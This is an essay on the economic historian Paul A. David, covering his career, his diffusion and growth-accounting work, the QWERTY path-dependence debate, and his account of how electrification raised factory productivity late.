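# Paul A. David, economic historian: his career and ideas

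## Training, posts and collaborators

Paul A. David (1935–2023) was an American economic historian who taught at Stanford University from 1961 and divided his time between Stanford and Oxford from 1993. He worked mainly on how technologies spread and why their economic effects take so long to appear, but also wrote about slavery, birth control, the history of science and, late in life, climate policy. His reputation outside economic history rests on two short articles. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), about the survival of the standard English typewriter keyboard, is among the most cited works in economics. The other, from 1990, compares the slow gains from computers with the equally slow gains from electric power. It still comes up in policy debate. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cited it in *The AI Moment?* (2026), a speech on artificial intelligence,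 as a source on how much had to happen before electricity raised productivity.

The fullest account of his life is Guinnane and Wright's *Paul A. David* (2023), a memoir for the British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Both had close ties to David, who advised Timothy Guinnane's doctoral dissertation and wrote several papers with Gavin Wright, a Stanford colleague. They are nonetheless frank about the work he failed to finish and about later research that contradicted him.

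Their dates look wrong, though. They give his birth as 24 March 1935 and his death as 22 January 2023, whereas All Souls College's *Professor Paul David* gives 24 May 1935 and 23 January 2023. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences obituary, *Paul A. David, who made Stanford a leading center for economic history*, gives the same dates as All Souls, and its writer had spoken to his daughter. May is very likely the right birth month, because a friend proposed a conference for his eightieth birthday in May 2015.

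### Harvard, Cambridge and the Chicago manuscript

David's father, Henry David, was a historian of the American labour movement who taught at Columbia University. Paul David studied history and economics as a Harvard undergraduate (1952–56), and in his final year he took a graduate course from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. A Fulbright scholarship then paid for two years at the University of Cambridge, where he formed lasting ties with the economic historians M.M. Postan and H.J. Habakkuk and the economist R.C.O. Matthews. Guinnane and Wright think those years gave him more feeling for history than most of his American contemporaries had.

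In 1958 he returned to Harvard for a doctorate and joined Gerschenkron's seminar, one of the places where cliometrics began. Cliometrics is the study of economic history with explicit economic models and quantitative evidence. Its practitioners first called it the New Economic History; the later name combines Clio, the Greek muse of history, with "metrics", for measurement. To explain a farmer's reluctance to buy a machine, a cliometrician would collect prices, wages and farm sizes and work out whether the machine would have paid for itself, while an older style of historian might have described rural attitudes.

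Gerschenkron set high standards and encouraged a friendly rivalry among students who did this kind of work, though he did not do it himself. *Reflections on the Cliometrics Revolution*, a Times Higher Education review of a book of interviews with the field's founders, lists David, John Meyer, Albert Fishlow and Peter Temin as products of Gerschenkron's "workshop".

By the time Stanford offered him a job in 1961, David had written 900 pages on the economic history of Chicago, with tables, formulas, appendices and addenda. He never submitted them. Guinnane and Wright say the reasons are unclear but point to a saying among Gerschenkron's students that "nothing was ever quite good enough". David knew that Gerschenkron had made Fishlow spend two more years revising a finished thesis on American railroads. That explanation comes from a biography of Gerschenkron by his grandson, and it is a reasonable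 guess about David's motive.

David started at Stanford as an assistant professor without a doctorate, which was common for people about to finish, but getting tenure without one was unusual. Guinnane and Wright write that Stanford had promoted him to a tenured post by 1969, when Oxford made him an offer, with Gerschenkron's strong support. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences dates his tenure to 1966 and his full professorship to 1969, so the Oxford offer may have prompted his promotion to full professor rather than his tenure. When he held a visiting chair at Harvard in 1972–73, he still had no Harvard PhD. The university awarded him one in 1973 for his published articles, and essentially the same articles became his first book, *Technical Choice, Innovation and Economic Growth* (1975).

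### Diffusion and growth accounting

Two technical ideas run through those articles and most of what came after.

The first is diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users after its invention. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, wrote that the contribution of new technologies to growth depends largely on how and how fast they spread. David's first study of the subject, published in 1966, came out of the Chicago research and concerned the mechanical reaper, which Midwestern farmers took about twenty years to adopt in large numbers. In 1969 he wrote a more general treatment, which circulated as a Stanford memorandum and was published only after his death, as David (2025), *A contribution to the theory of diffusion*.

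David's general argument explains why the share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows a stretched S when plotted against time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. One explanation treats adoption like an epidemic, in which people hear about the technology from existing users. David's explanation works even if everyone already knows about it. Some people would gain more from the technology than others, and its cost falls over time, so those with the most to gain buy first. If most people's gains cluster around the middle of the range, adoption speeds up when the cost falls to that level and slows down again once the cost drops below it.

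Both accounts produce an S-shaped curve, so the curve alone is not enough to distinguish them. David made a related point in 1969, when he argued that modellers can always find some combination of assumptions that yields the right shape, and so should check the assumptions directly, including how users actually differ. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, later suggested one such check, looking at how much each adopter uses the technology. When one person's benefit does not depend on how many others have adopted, David's account implies that average use falls as less keen buyers join. On the epidemic account, average use stays constant because the people who happen to have heard of the technology are a representative sample of everyone.

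The second idea is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. Economists usually measure its growth by subtracting the growth of those combined inputs from the growth of output.

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

In a hypothetical economy, output grows 3 per cent a year, labour 1 per cent and capital 2 per cent, and labour receives 70 per cent of income. Labour accounts for 0.7 points of the growth and capital for 0.6. The remaining 1.7 points are the "residual". It includes technological progress, with which people often equate it, as well as measurement error and anything else the inputs miss.

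David's guide here was Moses Abramovitz, who had come to Stanford in 1948, according to *An Interview with Moses Abramovitz* (Field, 1993). In the 1950s Abramovitz and Robert Solow had established that the residual, which Abramovitz called "a measure of our ignorance", accounted for most American growth. Abramovitz and David worked together on the long-run sources of that growth from the early 1970s until 2000, when they published a long chapter in *The Cambridge Economic History of the United States*.

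### Building up Stanford

David chaired Stanford's economics department from 1979 to 1983. Wright, in *In tribute*, recalls that he was "infamous in the dean's office" for how vigorously he pressed the department's interests. As chair he proposed a Center for Economic Policy Research and led the group that planned it. The centre is now the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), and a grant to its programme on technological innovation supported the research for the QWERTY article.

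Abramovitz had laid the groundwork for economic history at Stanford, and David recruited or helped to recruit Nathan Rosenberg, Wright himself, Avner Greif and Ran Abramitzky, all of whom became full professors of economics there. Rosenberg's interests were the closest to David's. Wright regards David's diffusion model as in many respects a formal version of Rosenberg's historical accounts of why inventions spread slowly. According to Wright, people at Stanford believe the university has trained more active economic historians than any other. Although this is Stanford's own assessment, the hires do suggest an unusually large commitment to a field that many economics departments treat as optional.

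During these decades, David and Warren Sanderson studied how American couples limited the size of their families in the nineteenth century, before modern contraception. David and Wright also studied why the United States came to lead the world in minerals, and later studied electrification and factory productivity.

W. Brian Arthur was never a co-author on the same scale, but he was the colleague with whom David talked through path dependence, the idea that the eventual outcome of a process can depend on early, even accidental, events. Arthur (1994), in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, describes how they met after he moved to Stanford in 1982. Arthur was already collecting papers on the history of the typewriter keyboard and using it as an example in talks. For the sake of argument, David raised the standard objection that if a better keyboard existed, people would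 be using it. They discussed the matter for two years, and in late 1984 David began his own research on typewriters.

The article's success led many economists to believe for some time that Arthur had formalised David's ideas, which Arthur regretted. Arthur is an interested party, but he generously notes that David had written several pages on path dependence in the 1975 book, years before they met. His account also fits the article's first footnote, where David wrote that his references recorded only part of his debt to Arthur. The two seem to have reached the idea separately. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the EH.net website, traces David's version to older work by economists on machines and facilities that have to fit together, and Arthur's to positive feedback in the natural sciences.

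### Oxford and Maastricht

From 1993 David spent about half of each year at All Souls College, Oxford (the Stanford obituary dates his election as a senior research fellow there to 1994). He officially retired from Stanford in 2002 and became the first senior fellow of the Oxford Internet Institute, where he stayed until 2008. His main subject in these years was the organisation of scientific research. He had begun studying it with the economist Partha Dasgupta, in papers from 1987 and 1994 on why academic scientists hurry to publish their findings while company researchers keep theirs secret.

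His third base was Maastricht in the Netherlands, where he was a research professor and then a professorial fellow at UNU-MERIT, a joint institute of the United Nations University and Maastricht University that studies innovation. Luc Soete, a friend and colleague there for decades, wrote the United Nations University's *In Memoriam Paul David*. Soete writes that David was constantly travelling between European seminars and expert committees, and that in his own talks he often ran out of time before he got past the introduction.

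Much of this European work was advice to governments. David had taken part in policy discussions at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, since the late 1970s. His most consequential advice was probably "smart specialisation", which he wrote with Dominique Foray and Bronwyn Hall for a European Commission expert group in 2008–09. They advised regions to concentrate their public spending on research and innovation in a few fields where they have some prospect of an advantage, instead of spreading the money thinly or copying other regions. Soete thinks this advice had more political impact than anything else David did in Europe. Foray had also worked with him on the more academic question of which kinds of knowledge people can write down and which they can pass on only through practice.

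David turned to climate policy in his last working years. He and Adriaan van Zon of UNU-MERIT modelled how to time research and investment to stabilise the climate. He gave his last seminar in Maastricht on that subject in May 2018.

### Honours and unfinished books

David became a fellow of the Econometric Society in 1975, held a Guggenheim fellowship in 1975–76, and spent 1977–78 at Cambridge as Pitt Professor of American History and Institutions. Stanford named him William Robertson Coe Professor of American Economic History in 1978. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 1979, according to its *Paul A. David*; the British Academy elected him in 1995 and the American Philosophical Society in 2003. He was president of the Economic History Association in 1988–89 and later of the Western Economic Association International. He was the latter's president-elect when he supplied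 a short biography to FOSS 2010, a meeting on open-source software.

Two volumes of essays appeared in his honour. His former students Guinnane, William Sundstrom and Warren Whatley edited *History Matters* (2004), and Foray, Hall and two other colleagues edited *New Frontiers in the Economics of Innovation and New Technology* (2006). In 2015 Soete suggested a conference called "Standing on the Shoulders of Paul David", at which friends would each build on one of David's unfinished papers. David replied with four reasons for dropping the title. The last was that David thought Isaac Newton's famous remark about the shoulders of giants was a jibe at his short rival Robert Hooke rather than a show of modesty.

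After Chicago, David planned a book comparing the reaper's adoption in America and Britain, but abandoned it. He promised another on the origins of open science (research under norms of prompt disclosure and credit for whoever publishes first), and spent nearly twenty years on the topic without finishing the book. His 1989 presidential address to the Economic History Association was about path dependence, the idea for which he was by then famous, but he did not submit it for publication. He did not submit the Marshall Lectures he gave at Cambridge in 1992 either. Soete found a bookseller advertising a collection from a 1986 conference in Venice, with David as one of its editors and a publication date of 31 December 2030.

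David often wrote two versions of a paper, a long one and a short one for the *American Economic Review*. The short versions of his keyboard and electricity papers, six and seven pages long, made his name, while specialists read the long ones. A short 1998 paper on open science drew much less attention, but the conference format of these papers probably helped, because it imposed a deadline and left little room for the footnotes he loved.

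His friends give different explanations for his unfinished work. Guinnane and Wright describe someone "always in pursuit of his next new idea", while Soete saw him as a perfectionist who would not release a paper until it met an impossible standard. Restlessness seems the better explanation for the abandoned books, but perfectionism (or Gerschenkron's example) looks more plausible for the lectures, which he had already written and delivered.

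In 2025 the journal *Industrial and Corporate Change* devoted an issue to his memory. In *Introduction to the special issue honoring Paul David*, Wright, Bresnahan and colleagues (2025) stress that he saw connections between nearly all his subjects, even when they looked scattered. IDEAS/RePEc, an index of economics research, lists articles in the issue by Foray and Soete on assessing innovations and by Timothy Bresnahan on information technology and growth. The issue also includes a paper on diffusion that David wrote in 1969.

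## Path dependence and the QWERTY keyboard

In a 1985 article, David asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard starts with QWERTY when nothing about computers requires it. His explanation starts with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whom David counted as the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. Sholes applied for a patent in October 1867. On his machine the typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, swung up and hit the paper from below, where the typist could not see what was printed. If the typist struck keys in quick succession, the typebars could clash and jam. Each later keystroke then printed the stuck typebar's letter again, until the typist lifted the carriage to look.

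Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce these clashes. In March 1873 his backer, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker E. Remington and Sons, whose mechanics nearly finished the layout within months. The machine cost $125 and went on sale during a depression, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimated that the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

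Rival makers also had ways to avoid the jamming. Some used no typebars, and two successful machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard. The letters in its home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it as an option.

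David's explanation for the change was touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. He gave three reasons why it led to lock-in, a state in which users stay with one standard because switching alone does not pay:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter is of little use to an office without someone who can type on it, and the skill is of little use without machines. Offices bought the machines, but they had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another employer.
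- **System-wide economies of scale.** Each QWERTY machine gave the next learner a reason to choose QWERTY, and each QWERTY typist gave the next office the same reason. The cost of using the whole system therefore fell as it spread.
- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** Typists could not cheaply unlearn a layout. Manufacturers, on the other hand, were finding it easier to change theirs, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

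The timing is plausible. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, quote a letter that Densmore typed in November 1872 on a new arrangement of keys. It was only his second letter on that layout, and he wrote that he was already getting "quite familiar with it". Changing layouts was apparently easy for a beginner in 1872, but would have become much harder once people had learned to type without looking.

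### The urn model

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) defined path dependence more strictly than he had in 1985. Under this definition, a random process is path dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its history. Shuffling cards is not path dependent, because enough shuffling erases any trace of the original order.

In 1985 David showed how early choices could matter so much by comparing typists' choices of keyboard to draws from an urn. Suppose the urn starts with one QWERTY ball and one Ideal ball. Each draw stands for one typist's choice, and the ball goes back with another of the same kind. QWERTY's chance on the first draw is 1/2. If it comes up, two of the three balls are now QWERTY, and its chance rises to 2/3. After a second QWERTY draw, its chance is 3/4.

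Both keyboards survive in this simple urn, though the early draws have a lasting effect on their shares. The chance that the first two draws are both QWERTY is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two Ideals is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Every possible tally remains equally likely however many draws there are. Each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills up, so they settle down, but QWERTY's share is as likely to settle near 30 per cent as near 90 per cent.

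For one keyboard to take the whole market, the leader's chance of being chosen has to exceed its current share. If x is QWERTY's share, one rule that does this is:

chance of choosing QWERTY = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

A share of 2/3 now gives a chance of (4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5, and a share of 4/5 gives a chance of 16/17. Whichever keyboard is ahead tends to pull further ahead, and one eventually takes the whole market. An even split is the only other balance point, and random draws push the shares away from it.

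David relied on a theorem by Brian Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski instead of writing down a rule like this himself. Under the theorem, if the advantages of being ahead grow without limit, one colour's share converges to 100 per cent with probability one, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

Arthur also developed an economic model of the process, which he circulated in 1983 and published in 1989. In his model, two kinds of users arrive in random order, each with a natural preference for a different technology, and both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. If one technology gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone who arrives afterward chooses it, including those who would naturally prefer the other. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, treated Arthur's and David's articles as complementary and found that each had about 4,200 citations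 by June 2011.

David thought expectations could make a small lead decisive even sooner. Buyers who expect a keyboard to win have a reason to choose it now.

### Whether the Dvorak keyboard was better

To show that QWERTY was a bad choice, David also needed a better keyboard to compare it with. His main candidate was the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1936. David wrote that its users had long held most of the world's speed-typing records, and that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that the gains from using it would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

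In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior and concluded that it was about as good as any alternative. The Navy study is weak evidence against QWERTY. According to Galbraith and Kay, its author was Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who stood to earn licence fees if people adopted his keyboard. In 1956 the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, published a test with 20 typists. Those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and the study recommended that the government not switch.

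Liebowitz and Margolis also cite three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak typists were 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster, but see no clear advantage in these results. Kay disagrees and argues that in a competitive market a gain of a few per cent would normally be enough for the better product to win. His argument is convincing for new learners, who have nothing to unlearn, but less so for trained typists. Someone who loses a month's output to retraining and then works 5 per cent faster needs 20 months to make it up. Gains this small are compatible with lock-in, but they imply a much smaller loss from it than the Navy result did.

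The Navy result also fits badly with David's own explanation. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would profit even if the typist left after a month, so the fear of losing trained staff could hardly have stopped firms from retraining them. Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch.

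David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that this test is circular because it assumes that markets will correct any failure worth correcting. He was right that private profit and social benefit can differ, but this doesn't support the ten-day figure. His better argument was that comparing keyboards today covers only the end of the process, while a full account would add up the costs on every earlier generation of machine, including the cost of making a poor standard tolerable. David did not attempt this and thought more modest historical case studies would be more fruitful.

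### Whether large losses can persist

Liebowitz and Margolis objected more broadly that David's picture of the market left out the people with most to gain from ending lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their objection that it has "little or no role for entrepreneurs". The owner of a much better keyboard could rent out machines, offer guarantees or sell below cost to attract the first users. If lock-in causes a large loss that can be corrected, someone can profit by correcting it. On this view, any losses that persist should be small or too costly to fix.

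In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) used a laboratory experiment to test whether a head start could protect an inferior product. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that 80 people took part in groups of four. Each group played 15 rounds, with only one platform, usually the worse one, available for the first five and a choice of two after that. Players were of two types, comparable to buyers and sellers, and did better when their platform had more of the other type and fewer of their own.

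The payoffs made it hard for a player to leave the worse platform on their own. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reproduces one version in which each player earned 9 points a round after fees if all four were on the better platform, and 7 if all four were on the worse one. A player who moved to the better platform alone earned only 1.

Even so, none of the 60 markets got stuck on the worse platform. When the better platform arrived late and cost more, it still had 90 per cent of the market after four rounds. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the theory "probably should be laid to rest".

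This seems too strong. Four people who choose again every round can coordinate much more easily than thousands of typists and offices. The players also had no skills to relearn, so the experiment tested a head start and expectations but left out the quasi-irreversible investment in David's explanation.

The result is also fragile. Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got a similar result with the original payoffs. They then raised one payoff, which a player earns by being the only one of their type on the worse platform with both players of the other type, such as a lone seller with two buyers. In the version above, it rose from 13 to 24 points before fees. The change gives nobody a reason to leave once all four players are on the better platform, yet coordination broke down. The better platform's share was below 30 per cent in the last ten rounds,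 but had stayed above 80 per cent with the original payoffs once players had some practice. They also found that starting with the worse platform made it harder to coordinate on the better one later. The two experiments suggest that small groups can escape a bad standard, though not reliably.

### Accident or design

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, also challenges David, arguing that QWERTY was very well engineered. On the early machines the typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Some letters had numbers or punctuation marks on either side, but others had to sit next to each other. Kay (2013) shows in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that most of these neighbouring letters rarely appear together in English. H and N are both common, for instance, but they seldom appear side by side outside names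 such as John.

Kay tested this by counting how often neighbouring typebars would have struck in succession if *A Tale of Two Cities* were typed on a Remington No. 7, an 1896 model. This would have happened 158 times with QWERTY, about once every 860 words, compared with 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one. He argues that the German, French and Italian versions also kept rare letter pairs together, with letters swapped to suit each language.

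Kay has changed his mind about what this implies. In 2011 he presented his results as support for David and Arthur, because QWERTY had solved a temporary problem extremely well and then outlived it. By 2013 he was attributing its success to technical merit rather than historical accident. Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence. They think Sholes and Densmore kept the principle behind the layout as a trade secret. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the keyboard in a drawing but makes no claim about it, and the roughly 600 documents they examined contain only a few minor references to keyboard design.

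The counts are good evidence that Sholes knew what he was doing, but the evidence for a trade secret is much weaker. Inventors guarding a secret might well avoid writing about the layout, but so might inventors who saw it as one technical fix among many.

A deliberate design can still be an "accident" in David's sense. He explained in 1999 that the decisive choice could be rational and even predictable. It was accidental because the people making it were not weighing the consequences that later turned out to matter. Kay's results make it clearer that Sholes was trying to stop typebars from jamming, a problem that modern keyboards don't have.

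Galbraith and Kay need a separate explanation for why QWERTY survived after that problem went away. They suggest that it makes typists alternate hands often, which tends to be faster, but their comparison uses only the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triplets. They also point out that people can now rearrange a keyboard with software but almost never switch to another layout. This rules out the cost of new hardware as the obstacle, but not the cost of retraining, which was the part of David's explanation that concerned typists.

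### Whether path dependence has to be inefficient

David's most general reply was that his critics had focused on the wrong question. A process can have several possible outcomes, none better for everyone than the others, and earlier events can still determine which one occurs. Driving on the left or the right is a simple example. In a 2007 article also called *Path Dependence*, he distinguished path dependence from "QWERTY-effects", in which decentralised markets fail and lock people into an inefficient outcome. On this definition, path dependence does not require inefficiency, so the concept would still be valid even if QWERTY were the best keyboard.

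This is a sensible distinction, but the critics found the claim of inefficiency in David's own work. In 1985 he wrote that competition had driven the industry into standardising on "the wrong system", although in the same article he said that his story was only illustrative and that how much of the world worked this way was "an open empirical issue".

In 1999 he also argued that sceptics should have to prove that QWERTY was efficient, because economic theory gives no reason to expect the best outcome when each user's choice affects the value of everyone else's. He was right about the theory, but it did not show that the outcome was bad. Calling QWERTY the wrong system required evidence of that, and the Navy tests were the strongest he had.

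### Railway gauges and electric power

Railways are a better-documented case that doesn't depend on typing tests. Douglas Puffert, David's research assistant on the QWERTY article, studied railway gauge, the width between the rails, in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2002). George Stephenson brought a gauge of about 4 feet 8½ inches from colliery lines in north-east England to the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Builders of connecting lines had a strong reason to copy it, because ordinary trains cannot run across a change of gauge. Engineers elsewhere started with other widths, and their neighbours copied those.

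A railway mainly needs the same gauge as the lines it connects to, so several regional standards could survive at once, unlike in the urn with strong reinforcement. Most railways in the American South used a 5-foot gauge until 1886, when the companies agreed to convert and moved thousands of miles of rail within about two days. Early choices shaped which gauges were used where, but the southern conversion shows that lock-in can end when the owners are few enough to coordinate and expect to share the gains.

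David and J. A. Bunn described another way out of lock-in in a 1988 article on electricity supply. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, which was expensive to send over long distances, while George Westinghouse and others sold alternating current, which could travel much further. The two systems were incompatible until engineers developed the rotary converter, which turned alternating current into direct current. A utility could then build a large alternating-current power station and still supply customers whose equipment needed direct current.

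David and Bunn called devices like the converter "gateway technologies". It made moving to alternating current much cheaper, since nobody had to scrap the old network first. It also helped direct current survive in some city centres for decades.

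## Why new technologies raise productivity late

David thought that lock-in explained only some cases of people keeping an old technology. Well-informed buyers who want to make money may rationally wait, because a new machine often doesn't pay until something else changes, such as its price, the cost of labour or the building that houses it. The economy then gets most of the benefit long after the invention, even if nobody has made a mistake.

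### The reaper

David first argued this in his 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. The twenty-year delay in its adoption ran from Obed Hussey's first sale in 1833 to the mid-1850s, according to Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*. David set aside ignorance and fear of risk as explanations and looked at costs. A reaper cost about as much to own on a small farm as on a large one, but it saved labour on every acre. It therefore paid only above a certain acreage:

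threshold acreage = yearly cost of the machine ÷ labour cost saved per acre

Suppose a reaper costs $20 a year and saves $0.50 of labour per acre. A farmer needs 40 acres of grain to break even. If higher harvest wages raise the saving to $0.80 per acre, the break-even point falls to 25 acres. A farmer with 30 acres may then refuse the machine one year and buy it the next without having learned anything new about reapers.

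Guinnane and Wright list three changes that David thought brought Midwestern farms over the threshold. Farmers cleared more land, reapers became cheaper, and harvest wages rose during the boom years of the Crimean War. Railway building was also competing for the same workers, according to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks.

David found in a 1971 study that many British farmers, by contrast, would have had to drain and rearrange their fields before a reaper could work well. Tenants had less reason than owners to pay for this work, and at pre-1875 costs the investment would not have earned enough to repay a loan at 3.5 per cent interest.

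The rule is weak because it treats every farm as a separate buyer. In my invented example, two neighbours with 20 acres each could reach the threshold by sharing a reaper. Many farmers did share, and Olmstead found large numbers of joint purchases in the records of the McCormick company, the best-known manufacturer. He argued that reapers also sold better because they had become more reliable. In *Beyond the Threshold* (1995), Olmstead and Rhode found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers. They also found local markets and cooperative exchanges where farmers could get reaping done without owning a machine.

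This is a serious problem for the threshold as a prediction of which farms would buy reapers, but less of one for the underlying cost argument. Neighbours shared reapers because one small farm could not justify the expense, and sharing had limits when everyone's grain ripened at about the same time. Guinnane and Wright also point out that in the 1860 census, farms with more land still tended to use more machinery.

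### From shafts to wires

David applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The paper addressed a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had raised in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this combination of rapid innovation and slow productivity growth the productivity paradox. David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) gives average growth in American total factor productivity as about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966 and only 0.04 per cent from 1966 to 1989.

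David answered that something similar had happened before. In the longer version of the article, *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), he suggested that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Edison had begun building central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. Steam engines still provided around 80 per cent at the turn of the century, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

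The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes the factories that electricity had to displace. One huge steam engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners often built upwards to keep the machines close to the engine, and made the walls strong enough to support the overhead shafts.

Electric motors entered these factories in two main ways:

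- **Group drive.** One motor turned a shorter shaft that powered a group of related machines. Owners could add motors to an existing factory this way, but they kept much of the old equipment and usually the old layout.
- **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor. Wires replaced the shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines in the order in which the work passed through them. Workers spent less time carrying materials back and forth, and one department could stop for repairs while the others kept running.

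Most of the productivity gain came from unit drive, which worked best in a new building, so owners of sound steam-powered factories had good reason to wait. In another invented example, an old steam-powered mill costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric factory would cost $85,000 a year to run plus $25,000 a year to pay for its construction, or $110,000 in total, so the owner should keep the mill. Once the mill wears out, a steam-powered replacement would also need a new building, at perhaps $20,000 a year. Steam would then cost $120,000 a year, making the electric factory cheaper.

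Electricity was also still getting cheaper. David calculated that its real price fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade, and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Larger power stations and regional networks caused much of the later fall, and they required changes in regulation and finance as well as engineering.

### The surge of the 1920s

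*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) provides the strongest evidence for this account. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in that period, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades.

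The improvement was also unusually broad, with TFP growth accelerating in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had already done extremely well in the previous decade. David and Wright used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that raises everything together, which he compared to yeast, and growth that appears in scattered places, which he compared to mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, as one would expect if a single technology was affecting nearly every industry.

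They found a more specific sign of electrification in the amount of capital per unit of output. Unit drive should have reduced this ratio, since factories no longer needed heavy shafts or such sturdy buildings. It rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but fell in 15 of them during the 1920s. Capital productivity also improved more in industries that electrified more.

The timing fits a piece of arithmetic that David used. A cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth after it passes the halfway mark. In a simple version, *s* is the share of output that firms produce with the new method and *g* is the fraction by which it cuts their costs:

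TFP growth = (*g* × yearly rise in *s*) ÷ (1 − *g* × *s*)

If adoption follows a symmetric S-curve, *s* rises fastest at 50 per cent. At that point the denominator is still shrinking, so TFP growth peaks slightly later.

But diffusion alone probably can't account for the size of the surge. If electric methods cut costs by 20 per cent, and their share of output rose from 50 to 80 per cent in a decade, they would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The actual increase in TFP growth was more than four points. Factory redesign may have saved far more than 20 per cent, or spread faster than electric power, but another cause could clearly have contributed.

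David and Wright proposed higher labour costs as an explanation. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted immigration, and legislation in the 1920s largely ended it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often. Electrified factories gave employers another reason to want reliable, long-serving staff, because a disruption at one point could hold up the whole flow of work.

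Industries with faster growth in output per worker also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. If firms had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen as output per worker rose. I think this pattern is good evidence that firms were reorganising production, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from electricity and how much from the labour market.

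### Testing the electricity story

Britain followed the same general pattern, but electricity seems to have been only part of the explanation. David and Wright report that British manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, and that the capital-output ratio fell in every manufacturing group. The acceleration was much smaller than in the United States. David and Wright suggest that American high schools were producing workers whom employers could easily train in new routines, while British apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement.

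Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, extended the comparison to Germany and Japan. They estimated that British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker in 1925 as American factories had in 1912. Labour productivity accelerated later in Britain and Japan than in the United States, as David's account implies. Germany electrified too, but its productivity growth of 2.8 per cent a year in 1925–38 was not statistically different from its growth in earlier good periods. They concluded that electrification was possibly necessary for an acceleration, but not sufficient.

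Their American results don't quite fit David's account. They separated the trend from the business cycle and found that labour productivity growth started to pick up around 1906, when electricity was still a minor source of factory power, which makes the 1920s look less like a sudden break. In a 2014 article that also used French data, Ristuccia and Solomou were more negative and found no general productivity boost from electrification.

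A general purpose technology is one that many industries use and that prompts further inventions in them. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested whether electricity fits this definition by looking at patents from the 1920s. They found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than the definition would suggest, and a narrower range than those citing chemical inventions. However, they counted citations in patents from the 1970s onwards, so they could easily have missed earlier influence. Factory owners who rearranged machines around electric motors also might not have patented anything. The result is therefore a better objection to calling electricity an unusually fertile source of inventions than to David's claim about factories.

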